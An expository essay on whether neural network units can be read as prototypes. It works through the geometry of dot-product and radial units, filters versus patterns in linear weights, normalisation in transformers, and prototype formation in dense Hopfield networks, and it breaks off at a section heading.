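# Reading neural network units as prototypes, and geometric explanations of what a layer does

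## What are a unit, a preferred input and a prototype?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a sequence of layers. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the outputs might be scores for "cat" and "dog". A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Because nobody writes the steps in between by hand, anyone who wants to know how the trained network works has to study it afterwards. A common way to start is to pick one small part of the network, called a unit, find the input that makes it respond most strongly, and treat that input as showing what the unit stands for. A further step is to call that input a prototype, a model example with which the unit compares every input. Whether that is right depends on what a unit computes and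 on what "prototype" means.

### The geometry of one unit

A unit is one scalar output of a layer. It takes the layer's inputs, a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …), multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function f:

a = f(w·x + b), where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The result a is the unit's activation. A widely used activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged: f(z) = max(0, z). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that ReLU was used in the first transformers, the family of networks behind today's language models.

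A unit with only two inputs can be drawn on paper. If w = (3, 4) and b = −10, the total is zero wherever 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, which is a straight line called the unit's boundary. The total is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. The points with a total of 5 lie on a parallel line, 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 15, and every other value of the total has its own parallel line. The weight vector w is perpendicular to all of these lines. If two points p and q lie on the same line, then w·p = w·q, so w·(p − q) = 0, which means that w is perpendicular to p − q, a vector along the line.

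How far is a point from the boundary? Start at x and walk straight towards the line, which means walking along w or directly against it. A step of length t changes the total by t × ||w||, where ||w|| is the length of the weight vector, here √(3² + 4²) = 5. The total reaches zero after a distance of

|w·x + b| / ||w||.

The point (6, 3) has a total of 18 + 12 − 10 = 20, so it lies 4 units of length from the boundary. On the positive side of the boundary, a ReLU unit's activation is the distance from the boundary multiplied by ||w||. The activation does not depend on where a point lies along a line parallel to the boundary. For example, the point (−394, 303) also has a total of 20, although it is 500 units of length away from (6, 3).

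Changing the bias moves the boundary without rotating it. Doubling both w and b leaves the boundary in place but doubles every positive activation, so if one unit has an activation of 20 and another has 10, we can't tell from those numbers alone which input is farther from its unit's boundary. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and the same distance formula applies there.

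A layer with d units produces d activations for each input to the network, and these can be read as the coordinates of a point. The space of all such points is the layer's activation space. The next layer's units take these points as their x, so their boundaries are flat in this space. The same boundaries can be curved in the space of input images, because the earlier layers stretch and fold that space. For a unit deep in a network, the x in the formula is therefore the previous layer's activations, not the picture fed into the network.

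A unit's preferred input is the input that gives it its highest activation within a stated set or constraint. Changing the set or constraint can change the preferred input even when the weights stay the same. Among the three points (2, 1), (0, 4) and (6, 3), the preferred input of the unit above is (6, 3), with an activation of 20. Among all points no more than 5 from the origin, it is (3, 4), with an activation of 15. If each coordinate can range from 0 to 5, it is (5, 5), with an activation of 25. Over the whole plane the unit has no preferred input, because its total grows without limit as the input moves in the direction of w.

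Many units in trained networks respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call such units polysemantic. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the unit's activation affect the network's behaviour for each of these kinds. A single preferred input can show at most one of the kinds. Partly for this reason, much recent work has moved from units to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The standard form calculates each entry's coefficient by taking a weighted sum of the layer's activations, adding a bias and applying an activation function. Each coefficient is therefore a unit in the sense defined here, with a flat boundary in the layer's activation space, and the question of what a unit's strongest inputs reveal applies to it too.

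### Where the idea of a prototype comes from

The relevant sense of "prototype" comes from the psychology of categories. "On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas", published by Michael Posner and Steven Keele in 1968, reports an experiment in which people learned to sort patterns that were distortions of a prototype. They then classified the prototype more easily than control patterns from the same category. People who had memorised a more varied set of patterns also did better on new, highly distorted ones.

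Eleanor Rosch applied the idea to everyday categories in the 1970s. Rosch and Mervis (1975) presented the view that some categories have an internal structure, with the clearest cases or best examples (the prototype) at the centre and other members around them. They contrasted this with an older view, in which a category has a short list of defining features and anything with those features is a full and equal member. Most people will call a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, though both are birds. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) reports that people in Rosch's 1973 experiments could pick out of a collection the item that best represented its category.

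The literature uses "best example" and "prototype" for at least four ideas, which differ even in a very small case. Suppose a kitchen holds four mugs, two of them 9 centimetres tall and two of them 11, along with some espresso cups that are 6 centimetres tall on average, and we measure only height.

A prototype can be the **average member** of a category, which need not match any actual member. The mugs in a kitchen may average 10 centimetres tall, for example, without any of them being that height. This sense is the closest to Posner and Keele's experiment. Some artificial networks have prototypes of roughly this sort. In a Hopfield network, the units feed back into one another, and their joint activity changes step by step until it settles. McAlister and colleagues show that after training on many noisy versions of one pattern, such a network can have a stable state that was not among the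 training patterns. Nearby starting patterns settle into this state, which stands in for examples that the network can no longer retrieve individually. This prototype is a state of the whole network, so it is a different kind of object from the preferred input of one unit.

The reference point can be **a stored example**, either one of the actual mugs or all four. Exemplar models of categorisation store every example with its label, compare a new item with each and add up the similarities. They can give the average a higher score than the stored examples without storing the average itself. Suppose the similarity between two mugs is 1 if their heights are equal, 0.9 if they differ by one centimetre and 0.6 if they differ by two. A new mug of 10 centimetres then scores 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, while one of 9 centimetres, which exactly matches two stored mugs, scores only 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. So a system's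 best response being to the average is weak evidence that the system contains the average. Posner and Keele left open whether people form the abstraction while learning the patterns or only when they first see the prototype.

**The ideal or caricature.** Mugs differ from espresso cups in height, and a caricature of a mug exaggerates that difference. If n is a norm and x is the thing to draw, the caricature is n + (1 + k)(x − n), with k above zero. If the average espresso cup is the norm, at 6 centimetres, and the average mug is 10 centimetres tall, then k = 0.75 gives a caricature of 6 + 1.75 × 4 = 13 centimetres, taller than any mug in the kitchen. *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures* (Rhodes, Brennan and Carey, 1987) tested the same operation on faces, using a program that represented a face by 37 lines through 169 points and exaggerated every difference in position from a norm.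 People identified caricatures of familiar faces faster than accurate line drawings. This is a clear case in which people respond fastest to something that is neither typical nor real, though it concerns recognising individuals and does not settle how people represent whole categories.

Categories that serve a goal, called goal-derived categories, show a similar pattern. In *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, Lawrence Barsalou (1985) found that closeness to an ideal predicted people's judgements of what is typical for both common and goal-derived categories, while closeness to the average predicted them only for common ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of foods to eat on a diet, where the ideal is zero calories, though hardly any food meets it.

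**The centre of a distance measure.** A rule might respond most strongly to mugs whose height is some number c, and less strongly the further a mug's height is from c in either direction. "Centre" describes the role c plays in the rule, so c could be the average height, the height of an actual mug or the height of the caricature. Psychologists often model similarity as closeness in a space, but Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, objects that spaces impose stricter constraints than prototypes need, and cites work in which a similarity model without a space fitted some semantic domains better. A neural network's activations are already coordinates in a space, so one can always calculate a distance there, but a unit's response may not depend on that distance.

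### Which of these can a preferred input be?

A ReLU unit could separate mugs from espresso cups by computing max(0, height − 8), with height in centimetres. A 9-centimetre mug gives an activation of 1, and an 11-centimetre mug gives 3. Among the objects in the kitchen, the unit's preferred input is an 11-centimetre mug. That mug is a real example, but the unit doesn't store it; the unit contains only a weight of 1 and a bias of −8. If the search covers all heights up to some limit, the preferred input is the limit itself, which is a caricature of a mug or something even more extreme. The average mug, with an activation of 2, is the preferred input only if the search excludes everything taller. No height is a centre for this unit, because the activation keeps rising with height. A 40-centimetre bucket gives 32, more than ten times the tallest mug's activation. Other formulas, or limits on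 the inputs, can make a preferred input a true centre.

Writers on neural networks often overlook these differences. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, describe prototypes as a way to get a "typical" image of the digit 5 from a network that recognises digits. But the procedure they describe searches for the input that maximises one component of the output, such as an image that is maximally dog-like for the model. As the bucket example shows, such an input need not be typical. They also report that the resulting images tend to look unnatural without further restrictions, and that researchers have therefore proposed various ways to constrain the search. I would expect this from the geometry above, because nothing in a weighted sum keeps the search near real images.

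### Two kinds of explanation, and why the difference matters

A functional explanation states what a unit or layer computes or contributes to behaviour, without saying how its activations are arranged. A geometric explanation derives the behaviour from the distances, angles, boundaries, regions and curved surfaces in that arrangement. For example, a table that pairs every address in a city with a fire station is a functional account of how the city assigns houses to stations, and it may be complete and correct. The geometric account is that each house belongs to the nearest station, so the border between two districts runs halfway between their stations. Someone who knows this can work out the station for a house not yet built, and how the borders will shift if a station moves. If the city in fact assigns houses by postcode, the geometric account gives definite but wrong answers near the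 borders.

A prototype reading is a geometric explanation of this sort. People rely on one, often without saying so, when they describe a unit by its strongest inputs and then use that description to predict what the network will do. Sparse autoencoders have made this routine, because they can yield millions of dictionary entries, far more than anyone could study by hand. Barez and colleagues describe automated pipelines that collect the inputs on which an entry is most active and infer from them the concept it captures. But by their own standard, a unit can be tied to the concept "blue" only if it responds strongly to the word, stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the network's output towards or away from blue things when manipulated. A list of top inputs bears on only the first requirement. In the kitchen example, the list would contain only mugs, and anyone who labelled the unit "mug"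 on that basis would predict that it does not respond to the bucket.

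## When does a unit's formula make its preferred input a prototype?

In the kitchen example, the bucket gave a higher activation than any mug because height − 8 has no upper limit. A unit that computes exp(−(height − 10)²) would rank the same objects differently. Its activation is 1 at a height of 10 centimetres, about 0.37 at 9 and 11, and practically zero at 40. Because this activation falls with distance from 10 centimetres, someone who calls that height a prototype will correctly predict that the unit does not respond to the bucket. Both units can separate mugs from espresso cups, so the difference comes from their formulas rather than the task.

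### A preferred direction or a preferred point

With more than one input coordinate, the new formula becomes exp(−||x − p||²), where p is a fixed point and ||x − p|| is the distance between x and p. A unit with this formula is called a radial unit, and a unit based on the weighted sum w·x is called a dot-product unit. Suppose one unit of each kind uses the point p = (3, 0), and the dot-product unit has no bias or activation function, so it computes p·x.

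| Input | Distance from p | Dot product | Radial activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 6 | 0.37 |
| (3, 4) | 4 | 9 | 0.0000001 |
| (10, 0) | 7 | 30 | below 10⁻²¹ |

Apart from p itself, (2, 0) is the nearest of these inputs to p, yet it has the lowest dot product, while the farthest input, (10, 0), has the highest. The input (3, 4) ties with p because both lie on the same line perpendicular to p.

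*Metric as Transform* (Sapkota, 2024) compares the two kinds of unit by their level sets, the sets of inputs that give a unit the same activation. For a dot-product unit, these are the endless parallel lines of the previous section, or hyperplanes in higher dimensions. For a radial unit, they are circles or spheres around p, so inputs with the same activation can't be arbitrarily far apart. The radial unit's activation is highest only at p, whereas the dot-product unit's activation has no maximum, with or without a ReLU.

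"Preferred input" therefore means something different for each. A radial unit's preferred input is p, or, if the search excludes p, the allowed point nearest to it. For a dot-product unit it helps to write the total as

w·x = ||w|| × ||x|| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and x. If all inputs have the same length, the total is highest when the angle is zero, that is, when x points in the direction w/||w||. This preferred direction belongs to the unit, but how far to go along it does not. The unit with w = (3, 4) from the previous section has the preferred direction (0.6, 0.8). Its preferred point under a limit on length, (3, 4), lies in that direction, but its preferred point under a limit on each coordinate, (5, 5), does not.

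Sapkota also uses small image patches to illustrate the difference. The reference is a soft bright blob, and the other patches run from black through the blob to plain white. The distance to the reference is smallest when a patch matches it. The dot product with the reference keeps growing as the patch gets brighter, so some patches score higher than the reference itself. The cosine of the angle ignores changes in overall brightness.

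Networks can learn with units that measure distances or with units that compute dot products. Sapkota tested both in the first layer of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. Average accuracy was 87.7% with 500 distance units and 89.7% with dot products. In a larger network for small colour photographs, the best of four runs reached 93.1% with distances and 92.8% with dot products. Dot products dominate largely because computers multiply matrices very fast. Most of the networks that people want to interpret use them, so it is important to know when a dot product can serve as a measure of distance.

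### When a dot product measures nearness

The squared distance between x and p is the dot product of x − p with itself. Multiplying out gives

||x − p||² = (x − p)·(x − p) = ||x||² + ||p||² − 2p·x.

For x = (10, 0) and p = (3, 0), the squared distance is 100 + 9 − 60 = 49. For x = (2, 0), it is 4 + 9 − 12 = 1. The large dot product of (10, 0) with p subtracts 60, but the squared length of (10, 0) adds 100.

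If every input has the same length R, the first two terms are the same for all inputs and only −2p·x varies, so a higher dot product always means a shorter distance. For example, among inputs of length 5, (5, 0) has a dot product of 15 with p and is 2 away from it, (4, 3) has 12 and is about 3.2 away, and (3, 4) has 9 and is 4 away. On the sphere of inputs of length R, the dot-product unit's activation peaks at a single point and falls off in every direction, as a radial unit's does. With a ReLU and a negative bias, the unit is active only inside a round cap on the sphere, and the bias sets the cap's size.

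The weights still don't fix a unique prototype. Doubling w doubles every total and leaves the ranking unchanged, so (3, 0) and (6, 0) are equally good candidates. The unit and the sphere together determine the point on the sphere nearest to both candidates, here (5, 0).

There is a second way for dot products to measure nearness, and it doesn't require inputs of equal length. Instead of ranking several inputs for one unit, it ranks several units for one input. Let unit k have the weights pₖ and the bias −||pₖ||²/2. The identity above then becomes

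||x − pₖ||² = ||x||² − 2 × (pₖ·x − ||pₖ||²/2).

The bracket on the right is the unit's total. Since ||x||² is the same for every unit, the unit with the highest total is the one whose point pₖ is nearest to x. This depends on the biases. For example, if p₁ = (4, 0) and p₂ = (1, 0), the input (2, 0) is nearer to p₂. Without biases, the totals are 8 and 2, so unit 1 has the higher total. With biases of −8 and −0.5, the totals are 0 and 1.5, so unit 2 has the higher total. The biases also move the border between the units to x₁ = 2.5, halfway between the two points.

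Each such point's Voronoi cell is the region of inputs nearer to it than to any of the others. The fire districts of the previous section are Voronoi cells if each house belongs to its nearest station. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) uses the same identity to connect ordinary layers with learning vector quantisation, an older method that gives an input the class of its nearest labelled prototype. A layer that calculates squared distances is a matrix multiplication plus a bias, like an ordinary layer, but the prototypes and the input determine its bias, whereas training can set an ordinary layer's bias to any value.

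Free biases move the borders. Without biases, unit 1 in the example also has the higher total at (1, 0), which is unit 2's own weight vector. Sapkota's drawings show this more generally. Layers of both kinds divide the space into regions with straight borders, but each centre lies inside its own region only in the distance layer.

Points that reproduce the borders are not necessarily the true prototypes, because other points can produce the same borders. With two units, the border is a flat surface, and any two points that mirror each other across it will reproduce it. The points (102.5, 7) and (−97.5, 7) give exactly the same decisions as (4, 0) and (1, 0), though they may be far from every real input. With more units, fewer sets of points work, but there is often still at least one. Adding the same vector v to every weight vector adds v·x to every total, so it never changes which total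 is highest. To make all the biases fit a nearest-point rule, v has to satisfy one linear equation per unit. A layer with d inputs has d + 1 free numbers for this, the coordinates of v and one constant added to all the biases. A final layer that chooses among 10 classes from 512 inputs can therefore almost always be rewritten exactly as a nearest-prototype rule, however it was trained, so being able to rewrite it this way is no evidence that the resulting points resemble the classes.

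Saralajew and colleagues point out that a distance also has a best possible value, zero, which makes it possible to reject an input that is far from every prototype. The highest dot product in a layer has no such reference value. An input unlike any in the training data can produce a very high dot product just because its vector is long.

### Do transformers give their units inputs of equal length?

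Transformers come closer to the equal-length condition than most networks because they contain normalisation layers. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector. Attention sublayers move information between tokens. MLP sublayers process each token's vector separately and contain most of the units that people try to interpret. Modern language models usually normalise the vector just before each of these sublayers, as *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes.

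The two common normalization methods are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the d coordinates from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared coordinate. After either method, the average squared coordinate is 1, so the squares add up to d and the vector has length √d. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) therefore describes both as projections onto a sphere of radius √d, with LayerNorm first removing any component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Removing this component seems to matter little in practice. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that the vectors inside language models have, on average, no component in that direction.

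However, the normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain, and LayerNorm then adds a learned bias, as *Traveling Words* (2023) notes in its geometric account of transformers. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) likewise notes that RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, is a projection onto a sphere only if the gains are ignored. Unequal gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, so the resulting vectors can differ in length.

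LayerNorm's gains can stop a unit's dot product from ranking inputs by their nearness to its weights, but the ranking holds if we measure distance before the gains and multiply the weights by them. For example, the vectors (1.41, 0) and (1, 1) both have length √2 before the gains. Gains of 2 and 0.5 turn them into (2.83, 0) and (2, 0.5). A unit with weights (1, 1) then computes a total of 2.83 for the first and 2.5 for the second, although the second is nearer to (1, 1), at a distance of 1.1 against 2.1. The unit would compute the same totals if we moved the gains into its weights, making them (2, 0.5), and fed it the original vectors. Those have equal length, and the first, which has the larger total, is nearer to (2, 0.5), at a distance of 0.8 against 1.1. LayerNorm's learned bias only adds a constant to the total, so it doesn't change the ranking.

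This covers the weighted sums that come directly after a normalisation layer. It doesn't cover the second layer of an MLP sublayer, which takes its input from the first without a normalisation in between. In models whose MLP units multiply two weighted sums, it covers each sum but not their product. Normalisation layers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves very short vectors slightly inside the sphere.

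Even where the ranking is exact, the nearest available input can still be far from the unit's preferred point. Normalisation discards length, so nearness here means pointing in a similar direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in size. An input with a cosine of 0.3 to a unit's preferred direction is far above that level and might well head the list of the unit's strongest inputs. Yet its distance from the preferred point is 1.18 times the radius of the sphere, so the sphere's centre is closer to that point than the input is.

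All these distances are in the layer's input space, where two texts that share almost no words can be close together. The preferred point on the sphere may be a vector that no text produces.

### Why the weights need not resemble any class

So far p has been a point that somebody chose. Training instead adjusts the weights to make the network's outputs correct, and weights that produce correct outputs can look unlike anything in the data.

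*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example. One sensor on the head records a brain signal mixed with a strong heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second sensor records none of the brain signal.

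The same thing happens when the unwanted variation is less tidy. Suppose that two classes differ by 1 on average in the first feature and not at all in the second, so the difference between their means is δ = (1, 0). Within each class both features have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, which means that when one is above its average, the other usually is too. The covariance matrix is

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

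For classes with bell-shaped scatter of the same shape, the best linear rule uses the weights w = Σ⁻¹δ. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so

w ≈ (2.78, −2.22).

A low value of the second feature raises the total, though neither class has low values there. The negative weight helps because the two features partly fluctuate together, so subtracting a multiple of the second cancels some of the fluctuation in the first. If the classes are equally common, w gives about 20% errors. The weights (1, 0), which unlike w point from one class mean to the other, use only the first feature and give about 31%.

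Multiplying by the covariance matrix undoes the effect: Σw = (2.78 − 1.78, 2.22 − 2.22) = (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, since it extracts a signal from the data, and the recovered direction a pattern, since it describes how the signal appears in the data. They prove that for a single output the pattern is

a = Σₓw / (variance of the output),

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the inputs together. (In the example, using Σₓ instead of the covariance within each class changes only the length of the result.) An equivalent recipe is to take each input coordinate in turn and measure its covariance with the output. Filter and pattern point the same way if the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and in general they don't.

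A unit's preferred input can lie along either the filter or the pattern, depending on the constraint. Among inputs of the same length, the one with the highest total lies along the filter, at a multiple of (0.78, −0.62). Among inputs that are equally typical of the data's scatter, meaning that they lie on the same ellipse x·Σ⁻¹x = constant, the one with the highest total lies along the pattern, Σw, at a multiple of (1, 0). Averages of real inputs also behave like the pattern. In this example, if we average the inputs with a certain high total, the second feature comes out at its ordinary value, so the average doesn't show that the unit has a strong negative weight on that feature.

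Haufe and colleagues tested how much a classifier's weights can differ from the signal's true pattern, using a simulation with 64 channels in which a signal, a stronger distractor and random noise overlapped. Across 100 data sets, the weights of an ordinary linear classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Two common ways of keeping the weights small or few raised this to 0.76 and 0.65, but the weights were still large in places where there was no signal. The patterns calculated from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) warns about the same error in brain scans, where a location with no information of its own can get a large weight because it helps to cancel shared noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls such inputs suppressor variables.

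In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) tested whether this problem arises inside deep networks as well as in brain scans. They used VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights that classifies photographs. For each unit they took a direction, removed from the unit's inputs the component attributed to its output along that direction, and checked how well a linear formula could still predict the output from the remainder. If the direction is the true pattern, the remainder should contain little information about the output. In the first layer the weight vectors did fairly well, so it is reasonable to read them as small pictures of what the units detect. In the higher layers they did hardly better than random directions. Directions estimated from the covariance between input and output did much better throughout.

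That last comparison slightly favors the directions from Kindermans and colleagues, who derived them from the same measure they used to judge them, though they judged them on new images. The weights' poor result is more informative. Kindermans and colleagues also found that one pattern per unit was not always enough. A ReLU discards negative totals, so the weights only have to cancel distractors among inputs with a positive total. In the network's last layers, a separate pattern for those inputs worked best.

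The same problem arises when researchers look for a concept's direction in activation space, often by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with and without the concept and using its weights as the direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) planted known concepts in images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They compared the classifier's weights with the pattern, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference between the average activations with and without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on three data sets, the weights separated the images better, but the pattern aligned better with the true direction. They defined the true direction by how activations differ between paired images with and without the concept. This definition suits a difference of averages, but it is also the right one for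 asking how the concept's presence changes the activations.

We need the filter to predict how a unit will respond to an unusual input, because the filter is what the unit computes, and we need the pattern to describe what its output varies with in ordinary data. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the weights only through the outputs they produce on the data. Two units that give the same output on every available input therefore have the same pattern, even if they would respond very differently to other kinds of input. The pattern is also still a direction, and moving farther along it keeps raising the total, so it doesn't give a dot-product unit the finite peak it lacks.

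### Four conditions for a prototype reading

A prototype reading claims that a unit measures nearness to a prototype and that the network uses it that way. This requires the activation to have a highest value that some finite input reaches. A radial unit's formula guarantees this, but a ReLU unit meets the condition only if something, such as normalisation, limits its inputs. An upper limit on the activation isn't enough. A sigmoid unit's activation can't exceed 1, but no finite input reaches 1, and the activation keeps rising as the input moves along the weight vector w.

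The activation must also fall off in every direction from the peak. With two input coordinates, a unit that computes exp(−x₁²) reaches its maximum of 1 at every point where x₁ is zero. These points form a ridge, and moving an input any distance along it doesn't change the activation. Similarly, a unit that outputs the absolute value of a weighted sum has a flat valley where its activation is zero. A layer with thousands of inputs has thousands of directions in which this condition can fail, and looking at a list of inputs that strongly activate a unit checks very few of them.

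Third, the peak must lie near real data, because otherwise it has no group of inputs to represent. One can test this by comparing its distance from the nearest real inputs with the usual distance between neighbouring real inputs. The mirrored points (102.5, 7) and (−97.5, 7) would fail this test if the data lay close to the origin, even though they explain the layer's decisions perfectly. Filters that cancel distractors are especially likely to fail, because they point in directions along which the data vary little.

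Finally, later layers must use the activation as a measure of nearness, which the unit's own formula can't show. For example, a layer with a single input x might have one radial unit centred on each whole number k, computing exp(−(x − k)²). If a unit in the next layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding k and adds up the results, the total is almost exactly 1.77x, which is linear in x. The radial unit at 3 has a finite peak, falls off on both sides and may be centred in the middle of the data, but the next layer uses it only to help compute a position along a line, where 3 has no special role.

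## When does training produce units that look like prototypes?

The weights of a trained network sometimes look like handwritten digits, but weights can classify well without resembling anything in the data. Whether they resemble the data depends on the activation function and on what the training procedure rewards. The clearest demonstration comes from a family of networks in which one exponent has a large effect on this resemblance.

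### From features to prototypes

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, started from the Hopfield network described in the first section. It has N units and K stored vectors ξ₁, ξ₂, …, its memories. The entries of the memories and of the current state σ are all 1 or −1. Every state has an energy

E(σ) = −[F(ξ₁·σ) + F(ξ₂·σ) + … ],

and the network changes one entry of σ at a time, always in the direction that lowers the energy. The dot product ξₖ·σ is the overlap between memory and state: the number of entries on which they agree minus the number on which they differ. The original network uses F(x) = x². Krotov and Hopfield used F(x) = xⁿ with a higher power n, which makes the energy drop more sharply near each memory.

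A higher power also lets the network store more memories. The original network can reliably recall about 0.14N random memories, but with power n the limit grows in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹. Krotov and Hopfield stored 2,000 random memories in a network of 100 units. With n = 2 or 3 the network could not recover them, but with n = 5 or more each of the 10,000 random starting states settled into one of the memories.

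To classify images, they joined the 784 pixels of a digit and 10 label entries, one per digit class, into a single vector. They fixed the pixels, started every label entry at "off" and updated the labels once. The labels add only a small amount s to the pixels' overlap a, so the effect of a label on the energy depends on F(a + s) − F(a) ≈ s × F′(a), where F′ is the derivative of F. The score of digit c then becomes

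g(ξ₁,c × f(ξ₁·v) + ξ₂,c × f(ξ₂·v) + … ), with f = F′,

where v holds the pixel values, ξₖ,c is memory k's entry for label c, and g squashes the sum into a fixed range. This is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Each memory is a hidden unit whose incoming weights are the memory's pixel part and whose outgoing weights are its label part. The derivative of xⁿ is proportional to xⁿ⁻¹, so the activation function has power n − 1. If F is also zero for negative overlaps, as in the digit experiments, n = 2 gives ReLU. The word "memory" can mislead here, because this network doesn't store any images. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the classification error.

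Suppose an image has overlaps of 10, 8 and 8 with three hidden units. The best-matching unit supplies 10/26, or 38%, of the layer's total activation when n = 2, 44% when n = 3, 97% when n = 20 and 99.7% when n = 30. At low powers several units contribute to the classification, so each can represent a fragment that many digits share. Once the power is high enough that one unit almost entirely determines the classification, that unit's weights have to contain nearly everything that identifies the digit.

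Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. With n = 2 the test error was about 1.6%, in line with the best published results for comparable training, and every run with n = 3 had a lower error. They describe accuracy as still competitive at around n = 20. The weights changed much more than the accuracy as n increased. At n = 2 and 3, none of the weight images they displayed looked like a digit. At n = 20 many did, and at n = 30 most showed whole digits or large parts of digits.

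They also made two counts that don't require anyone to judge pictures. They first counted the digits each hidden unit votes for, meaning those to which its outgoing weight is close to 1. At low powers most units voted for three to five digits, while at n = 30 more than 40% voted for exactly one. More than half of the units could still have voted for several digits or none. Then, for each test image, they counted the other units that contributed at least 0.9 times as much to the decision as the top unit. At low powers there were often many, while at n = 30 more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images had none. The second count is the stronger evidence for a prototype reading because it concerns how units contribute to the network's decisions.

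Krotov and Hopfield changed the loss and the temperature along with the exponent in these networks. For high powers they used a loss that puts far more emphasis on the worst mistakes. The temperature, T, is the number by which the network divides each overlap before raising it to a power. With a power of 30, an overlap of 0.9T gives 0.04 and an overlap of 1.1T gives 17, so T works almost like a threshold. They set T between 500 and 700 for high powers and between 30 and 100 for low ones. For vectors of 784 entries that are all 1 or −1, an overlap of 600 means agreement on 692 entries, while an overlap of 100 means agreement on 442, when chance alone would give 392. Most pixels in these images are close to fully black or fully white, so the images have similar lengths as vectors. A unit with a high power and a high temperature is therefore active mainly in a small cap around its preferred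 direction, much like the ReLU unit with a negative bias in the previous section.

Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023), in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, varied the power and the temperature separately in networks with 100 hidden units and 200 training digits. They wrote each unit's incoming weights as a sum of training images with positive and negative coefficients. At low powers, many images of different digits each contributed a little. As both settings rose, fewer images contributed, until a unit's weights were made up of a few images of one digit. But at intermediate powers and the highest temperatures, reconstructing a unit's weights still took about 50 to 100 images, and the weights lay near the centre of their class. The same network can therefore learn prototypes that resemble either class averages or individual examples. The small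 training set favours prototypes that resemble individual examples, since there was one unit for every two images, compared with one for every 30 in Krotov and Hopfield's experiment.

The units also learned differently in the two regimes. With n = 3 they spread over most digits at the same time, while with n = 30 they all first came to resemble a 1, and groups then split off in a fairly reproducible order. In one run, the units that ended as 3s were identical to those that ended as 5s until about training round 1,800.

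### Prototypes that no unit holds

A Hopfield network can also form prototypes without any such training. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) explains that when a network stores three random patterns, the pattern made by majority vote on each entry can also be a stable state, even though it was never stored. This mixture agrees with each of the three patterns on three quarters of the entries. It is an error when the patterns are random, but when they are variations of a common prototype, the majority vote removes the variations and leaves the prototype.

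Cowsik and Sriram (2026), in *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models*, study this for patterns that form a family tree. They start from a root pattern, make several noisy copies of it, then noisy copies of those, and so on, and store only the last generation. They then calculate which ancestors are stable states. In an example with n = 3, seven generations and a 25% chance of flipping each entry, the result depends on the number of branches at each fork. With 6 branches, only the stored patterns are reliably stable, because each ancestor has too few descendants to support it. With 15, every generation is stable. With 60, the many stored patterns obscure the differences between branches of the tree, and only the root is stable.

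They found a similar progression with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, when they started the network from one picture of an ankle boot. At high powers the network stayed at that picture. At lower powers it settled into a generic boot, then a generic shoe, and at the lowest powers a blank image. A higher power therefore led away from averages here, whereas in Krotov and Hopfield's trained networks it led towards prototypes. These results are compatible because a trained hidden unit can represent a fragment that several digits share, which a high power discourages. A network that stores complete pictures has no such fragments, so a high power makes it return the individual picture. Like the prototypes McAlister and colleagues described, the generic boot belongs to the whole network and not to any one unit.

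### Why output weights look like votes

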